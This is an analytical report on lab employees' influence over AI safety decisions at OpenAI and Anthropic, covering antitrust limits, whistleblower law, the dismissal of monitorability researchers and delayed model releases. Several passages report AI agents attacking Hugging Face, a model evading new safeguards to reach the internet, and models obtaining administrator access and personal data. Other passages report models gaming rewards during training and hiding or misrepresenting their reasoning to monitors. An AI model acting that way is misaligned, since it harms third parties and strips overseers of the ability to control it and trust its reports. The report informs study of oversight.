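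Antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to reach such an agreement themselves. According to The Irish Times, AI companies feared legal trouble if they agreed to slow down. They have reason to worry, because an agreement between rivals to delay products can be an illegal restraint of trade, and a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. However, rivals can legally lobby the government together, which is one advantage of a letter like "Pacing the Frontier".

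Alexander says that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, which is broadly true. US law exempts much union activity, but the exemption is strongest when workers pursue their own interests and do not combine with businesses. The Supreme Court has denied the exemption to unions that helped companies shut out competitors. In 1965 it also held that a union could lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose the same wages on other employers.

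The looped-transformer plan could fail this test if OpenAI's leaders encouraged it, because they would be using two groups of employees to make a deal with Anthropic that they could not lawfully make directly. The plan is also about what the companies build, which is further from ordinary union business than pay or hours. Alexander concedes that it may be on the border of legality, particularly if it looks like a "nod-and-wink deal" between chief executives.

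He expects any penalties to be weak and thinks the publicity would be worth it. This is optimistic, because companies harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, and the most serious antitrust offences are crimes. Prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge researchers who were trying to prevent a catastrophe, but a researcher deciding whether to join could not be sure of that.

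Staff at both labs would be in a stronger position if each group decided independently to strike over its own jobs and said so publicly. But this would reassure the other lab less, because neither group would have promised the other anything.

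## Speaking to outsiders: secrecy, dismissal and whistleblower law

An employee who cannot change her leaders' minds can tell what she knows to an outsider, such as a prosecutor or a journalist, who may be able to put pressure on the company in ways she cannot. This only works if she knows about the danger and her employer cannot silence her with a contract or by firing her. Most of the public disputes about speaking to outsiders have been at OpenAI.

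### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about the dangers of their models and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Whistleblower laws offered little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

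Time reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one who signed by name while employed at a lab.

The signatories asked AI companies to promise four things:

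1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

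OpenAI had already withdrawn its non-disparagement clauses, so the first promise would have required little further change. The fourth would have let an employee decide that the company's procedures had failed and then publish its secrets. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but a company and its critics could easily disagree about whether a process was adequate.

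The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee. A company hotline lets staff reach their own leaders, but the signatories also wanted a route to people those leaders did not control. Platformer complained that the signatories had given few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. The lack of detail made their warning harder to assess, though the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may explain some of it.

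### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company's agreements required staff to seek its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. An SEC rule bars anyone, including private companies, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

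OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a senator asked Altman in August for records of those changes, of employees' requests to make disclosures and of any SEC investigations.

Even if the complaint was correct, SEC rules would help only some safety whistleblowers. An employee could report that OpenAI had lied to investors about a dangerous model, but if the company had described the danger honestly and released the model anyway, she might have nothing to report to the SEC.

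### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a staff forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, its reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on the Superalignment team, thought the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies.

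OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. His account became public in June, around the time of the open letter, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses the two together. Aschenbrenner said the company gave him a formal warning for sending some board members a memo about poor security, and later dismissed him for sending three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI. He said that he had removed sensitive material first, that colleagues often shared drafts this way, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

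OpenAI treated the document as a leak. The company said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can sincerely object to employees sharing documents and still enforce the rule mainly against those who annoy their managers. If many researchers send drafts to friends at other organisations, managers can find a breach by almost anyone they want to remove. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar documents but had never criticised its security.

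### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The company responded that it took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them.

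The reporters had seen the emails, so this account does not depend on what people remembered after the attack. These employees knew about the weakness and told people who could have fixed it, but executives put the release schedule first. Executives at a large lab probably hear many warnings that come to nothing, which may partly explain their decision. Still, better monitoring would have been sensible even if an attack had seemed unlikely.

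In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The emails could help him prove that. If they do, the two employees' warning will have had consequences for OpenAI, though too late to prevent the attack.

Staff cannot warn anyone about behaviour they have not noticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI said in October its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay of events. OpenAI did not have those monitors in July. As agents do more of a lab's work, what employees know will depend more on how well the company monitors its agents and who can read the results.

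### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on monitorability, which is how much of a model's reasoning humans can follow by reading what it writes while it works. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators can read these steps to learn why an agent did something, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, investigators have less to read.

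Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended and was trying to get several labs to commit to preserving monitorability. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the three researchers, she also coined the term "pacing".

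#### The leak inquiry

The Journal later reconstructed the events in an article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

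METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's messaging system and through Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a secret technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began an investigation into the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source, according to Balesni, and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

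#### What each side said

When the news came out, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers described the reasons they had heard privately.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
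| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

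On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's article and pointed out that the leak had damaged their own attempt to get rival labs to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, to explain clearly how staff could work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

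Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and that he believed this was why it had dismissed him, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

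OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Their note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, alleged a significant breach of trust beyond anything described in the letter. They also said that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that the industry needed to preserve monitorability. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

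#### What the evidence supports

Neither side disputes that the three worked on safety, that OpenAI dismissed them after a leak inquiry, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. Both sides also agree that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers shared anything confidential, whether their messages broke the rules at the time, and why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that the use of the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He may be right, but an employer investigating a leak has reason to worry about conversations it cannot recover, and the deleted messages might have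 been the best evidence for either side.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved, who received it or which rule each person broke. The researchers have not shown that their warnings caused their dismissals, and they cannot easily prove that they never leaked anything. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

According to the Journal, the inquiry also involved other employees, so their treatment offers a useful comparison. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Its explanation would be more plausible if it had also dismissed people with no record of raising safety concerns.

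Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked similar questions in a letter dated 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, and the members gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

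Representative Casar had already tried this approach after the Hugging Face attack. In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that neither company had been as open as he and his colleagues had asked. Constantin reported that OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention the two employees who had warned executives before the attack.

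Altman could ignore the October letter because the Democrats were in the minority and could not compel answers. They take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee could then demand the records of the leak inquiry and question the employees involved.

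#### The effect on colleagues

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. His evidence is secondhand, but vague rules can plausibly have this effect.

Suppose a researcher thinks that each conversation with an outside safety group has a 2% chance of getting her fired. She might accept that risk once, but if she has 20 such conversations a year and the risks are independent, her chance of being fired that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Vague rules give her reason to avoid all of these conversations, whereas clear rules would let her avoid only the few that could get her fired.

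Some employees have criticised their labs openly and kept their jobs. When a small nonprofit accused OpenAI of using legal demands to intimidate it, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam publicly criticised the company and acknowledged that this might endanger his career. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) covers the dispute. Achiam was commenting on events that were already public, whereas employees who reveal something new about a model take a greater legal risk.

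### What California law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of what the signatories of "A Right to Warn" wanted. It protects some warnings about danger even if the company has broken no law. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the protection has three limits.

**Who is covered.** The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably qualified. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. The definition does not mention contractors.

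**Which dangers count.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the state's transparency rules for AI developers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

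- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

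Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These rules meet part of the second request in "A Right to Warn", but they do not give staff an independent expert organisation to turn to.

#### Would the law protect someone who told a nonprofit?

Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model can escape its controls and finds that it can. She reasonably believes it could carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. Her job and the danger both meet the law's requirements, so her protection depends on whom she tells.

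| She sends her findings to | Does SB 53 protect the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes |
| A colleague on another team | Only if the colleague is also covered and has authority to investigate or fix the problem |
| California's attorney general | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes |
| A private safety nonprofit | No |
| A journalist | No |

SB 53 does not list nonprofits such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, regardless of their expertise or whether the company hired them to examine its model. Permission to talk to METR would help an employee show that she had followed company rules, but SB 53 itself would not protect the conversation. Most California employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

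She could still have a case if she told her manager before she told the nonprofit. She would have to show that the protected report to her manager was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. Sending confidential test results to a nonprofit could be such a reason.

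Korbak would face the same difficulty if he relied on SB 53. His warnings to managers fit the law better than his conversations with METR. But he would have to show that he had warned of a specific and substantial danger, and a general concern that models were becoming harder to monitor might not be enough. He would also need evidence that those warnings contributed to his dismissal.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager, among others. It would not protect an engineer who reported a model that was dangerous but legal, and it does not cover reports to private nonprofits.

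### The federal bill and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The bill would protect current employees, former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public.

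The bill is broader than SB 53 because an employee would not have to predict 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department took too long to decide. But the bill protects only reports to government officials, Congress and people inside the company, so an employee who went only to METR would still lack protection.

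A 2019 EU directive protects people who learn through their work of breaches of many EU laws and report them. Since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive also covers contractors, shareholders and former staff. It protects only reports of suspected breaches of EU law, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous needs to connect the danger to one of the developer's legal duties.

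The EU's whistleblower directive lets staff take a warning to a wider range of people. They can report to their employer or directly to a public authority. They can also go public if those reports produce no adequate response in time, if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger, or if an authority is unlikely to deal with the problem or might expose them to retaliation. The preamble lists civil society organisations among those who can receive a public disclosure, so an employee who met these conditions might be able to go to a safety nonprofit. The directive does little for most employees of the American labs, who work in the United States, or for DeepMind's staff in London.

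### Which labs publish their policies

An employee can judge these risks more easily if she can read her company's whistleblowing policy before she needs it. OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in 2024, after the controversy over its exit papers. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an internal reporting channel and tell covered staff about their rights, but does not require them to publish the whole policy.

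Outsiders can look for gaps in a published policy, but they can't learn from it how the company treats people who rely on it. OpenAI was the most open of the seven about its policy before it became the subject of the dispute over Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, the outside safety assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, could give employees a safer way to raise concerns with an outsider. An employee who talks to an evaluator with the company's permission does not have to break a confidentiality rule. The evaluator can compare her account with internal records and what other staff say.

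This depends on what the evaluator may see and publish. OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation had already exposed disagreements about access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. In a September letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) expressed concern about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

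Although METR's outside investigators had restricted access, their report revealed how many agents had taken part and how they had coordinated. It influenced Coxon, an employee at a rival lab, who called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned within days.

In October Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its employees to share information with METR staff, except for categories with a high risk of leaking, including model architectures. OpenAI announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

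Both companies have a reason to protect these secrets, because a rival could copy a new architecture from a short description. But the three OpenAI researchers were worried about the design of models. An evaluator who cannot ask about architectures might not learn that a lab has made its models harder to monitor until the lab has trained one. She could still detect the change by testing whether the model's written reasoning matches its actions, but by then the lab would have spent a lot of money on the model and be less willing to abandon it.

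A lab could show the design to one or two evaluators who agreed not to describe it, and let them publish only whether it made the model harder to monitor. This would reduce but not eliminate the risk of a leak. Similarly, a second outside organisation could read the full report and confirm that the company had redacted only trade secrets.

Evaluators also need legal protection. SB 53 refers to employees responsible for managing risk, so it probably does not protect METR's staff from retaliation by a lab they don't work for. An evaluator who wanted to keep her access might therefore soften her criticism, as an employee with unvested shares might.

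Employees will tell evaluators little if they fear the conversation could later be treated as a breach of trust. A lab could reduce that fear with a written rule that any employee may answer an evaluator's questions without asking a manager first, and a short list of off-limits subjects. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. Such rules would burden the company very little compared with delaying a model.

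## Delayed and cancelled models: how much was the staff's doing

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs, citing safety. Many of their employees had been asking for more caution, and this may have influenced the decisions. But the leaders who made them were also dealing with an attack by OpenAI's own agents, alarmed lawmakers and plans to go public, any of which might have led them to hold back without pressure from staff.

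### From a test result to a launch decision

Safety staff take part in every major launch by testing the model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they look for dangerous abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The framework sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the upper level, Critical, needs them during development.

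Under the 2025 version of the framework, testers report on what the model can do, and other staff report on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the reports and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone he has chosen, then decides and may reject the recommendation. The board's safety and security committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

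Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision to release a model with one other person. Under the second version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, he and a "responsible scaling officer" received the test results and judged whether the evidence was good enough. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who later defended dropping the pledge to pause. Under version 3.0, employees collect the evidence in regular risk reports, but they still have no vote on a release.

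No tester at either company can stop a launch, but a critical report can make it harder to go ahead, because a chief executive who rejects a written recommendation creates a record that directors, or later a court, can read. Testers can also say how much time they need, though leaders don't have to grant it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests for catastrophic risks began, and had fitted those tests into one week although some employees objected. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests could be finished in a week, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

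The Wall Street Journal later reported that testers had worked 20-hour days and that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion a medium risk, and its framework allowed releases at that level. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the post-launch analysis.

Giving the testers two more weeks would have meant announcing the model after Google's conference instead of before it. Leaders kept the date, although this would have been a small sacrifice compared with holding back a model for months. The employees who objected had asked for more time but had not threatened to act if refused.

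### Security warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees also warned for years that outsiders could steal the company's technology. Five people described these warnings to Reuters, whose November 2026 report NDTV republished as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Staff first raised their concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to top executives and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

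Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

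Better security would have protected OpenAI's trade secrets as well as the public, so its leaders had a commercial reason to listen. By these accounts, they still put speed first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. But people who felt ignored have more reason to talk to a journalist than people whose warnings worked, so the report may make OpenAI's leaders look less responsive than they were.

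In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Employees had been complaining for more than three and a half years. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and researchers from the security firm Hacktron had used a rival's AI model to break into OpenAI. The timing suggests that leaders acted because of the break-ins rather than the complaints, although the complaints may have helped them decide what to fix.

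### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to DT Next, the two employees who had asked for closer monitoring months earlier told The New York Times that colleagues had also raised concerns about these tests, and that leaders had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Greg Brockman and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. Sam Altman was not closely involved, so some of the warnings may never have reached him.

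OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. The commercial cost seems to have been modest, since most of the freed computing power went to other models and OpenAI began giving Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

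Executives who had put the release schedule ahead of closer monitoring accepted a delay after the attack. The staff had been about as concerned before the attack as after it, so the attack explains the delay better than their concern does. The attack had also brought scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House.

Staff pressure may have grown over the same summer. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites AI commentator Andrew Curran, who thought people he knew at the labs began to change their attitudes in June as they watched more capable and persistent models in internal tests. If he is right, some employees were already more worried before the attack. But he was relying on his own acquaintances, and a change in mood does not show that anyone demanded anything.

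If leaders had a 75% chance of pausing after the attack alone, and a 90% chance with their staff also pressing them, the probability that a pause was due to the staff would be one sixth. The true numbers are unknown. But the more alarming the incident, the less staff could have added to the chance of a pause, even if nearly all of them wanted one.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September one of OpenAI's models got around new safeguards and connected to the internet without permission. OpenAI then reviewed its records and found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most capable models. At the end of October House Democrats were still asking Altman to keep the pause in place, so it probably cost OpenAI more than the August pause did. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and the Times both trace the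 pause to the failed safeguards, and neither describes employees demanding it.

On Monday 28 September OpenAI went further and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer the public in October. The Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra, but it gave up a new model less than a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

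OpenAI cancelled a planned release after its researchers raised concerns. This is the best evidence of staff influence in any of these decisions, because OpenAI would probably have gone ahead if the researchers had found nothing wrong or kept quiet.

It is less clear that the researchers had to pressure their leaders. An executive who has just discovered that a model escaped onto the internet may be glad to hear about problems with the next one before customers do. In that case, the researchers would have changed the decision by supplying facts that a tester who cared only about her salary could also have supplied. The evidence that safety-motivated staff can restrain a company would be much stronger if leaders had wanted to release the model despite those facts and backed down because the researchers would not accept it.

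OpenAI also had reasons to hold the model back regardless of what its researchers thought. Politicians were already investigating the company, and another attack by a model with a known fault would have been hard to defend in court. Three days after the announcement, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The company could act on its researchers' test results and still punish some of them for how they dealt with outsiders.

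### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* did not itself delay a model. Embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic adopted on its own, so the immediate commercial cost was small, but the essay made a later refusal to slow down more embarrassing.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other company leaders supported Amodei within hours. Amodei published at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "the right path forward" at 7 p.m.

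Coxon's resignation and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had already put the labs under pressure. But staff pressure cannot easily explain why four rivals with very different workforces took the same position on the same day. More likely, something was affecting all of them, or the others did not want to look reckless once Amodei had spoken.

Berkowitz suggested that the companies had a political motive, since offering to slow down might help them avoid harsher rules. The congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are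 supposed to control.

OpenAI's plans to sell shares are harder to interpret. Altman said in an interview released the same day that the company would not list in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a listing is expensive for a company that needs money, and it makes employees wait longer to sell their shares freely. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait after a bad summer.

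Anthropic went ahead with its listing and made cautious promises to investors. thezvi read its prospectus to mean that the company would admit the evaluators whether or not other labs did, but would pace development only if the whole industry did. Employees who wanted Anthropic to slow down alone had apparently not persuaded the company by late October.

### Employees who doubt their leaders

On 24 November Axios published the fullest account of what lab staff were saying in private, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

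Their fears were about specific behavior. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to get high scores, sometimes by going around safety measures. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

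Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were. Researchers who knew what the models could do once released feared that leaders would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

IBTimes UK noted that Axios named none of these employees. People who contact reporters are often more worried than their colleagues, and these two dozen are a tiny share of the thousands who work at the two companies. Still, they were describing what they expected their leaders to do, and had evidently not concluded that the staff could prevent it.

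Both companies were holding back models far more powerful than those available to the public because they had not made them safe enough, so the staff's fear does not prove that leaders had already overruled them. Some of that restraint makes commercial sense, since few customers would pay for a system that might attack them. The choice becomes harder when a model is safe enough to sell but the people who tested it still consider it unsafe.

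Axios' sources also described a possible compromise in which companies would keep their best models for internal use. A company could then satisfy employees who opposed a release while still using the model to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because unreleased models carried it out.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

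Six days after the Axios article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had made the decision at least a month earlier, so it was not a reply to the employees who had spoken to Axios. Its prospectus of 26 October already disclosed a delay of more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

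Anthropic's explanation seems to have changed between the two documents. In the prospectus, as Hindustan Times describes it, the company said it wanted better protection against the theft of its technology. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Amodei said the delay was meant to improve both alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The alignment work may have become more important during the autumn, or Anthropic may have emphasised whatever mattered most to each audience. Protecting the weights also serves investors, so that part of the delay can be explained without pressure from safety-minded staff.

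Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, but Anthropic had experienced some. According to its prospectus, four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, and one had obtained administrator access and someone's personal data. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's internal messages. Even if none of these incidents directly caused the delay, they gave leaders good reason to worry about security.

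#### What six weeks might cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay could use up nearly half of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, losing six weeks would be like losing about twelve weeks a year earlier. But pretraining is only one stage, and the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

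The delay could also reduce sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would increase sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $775 million in revenue. Anthropic has not said how much it expects the model to earn, so this is only a guess at the scale.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, so the delay did not seem to worry investors. But the rise does not show that they like safety delays. Techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that funds tracking certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

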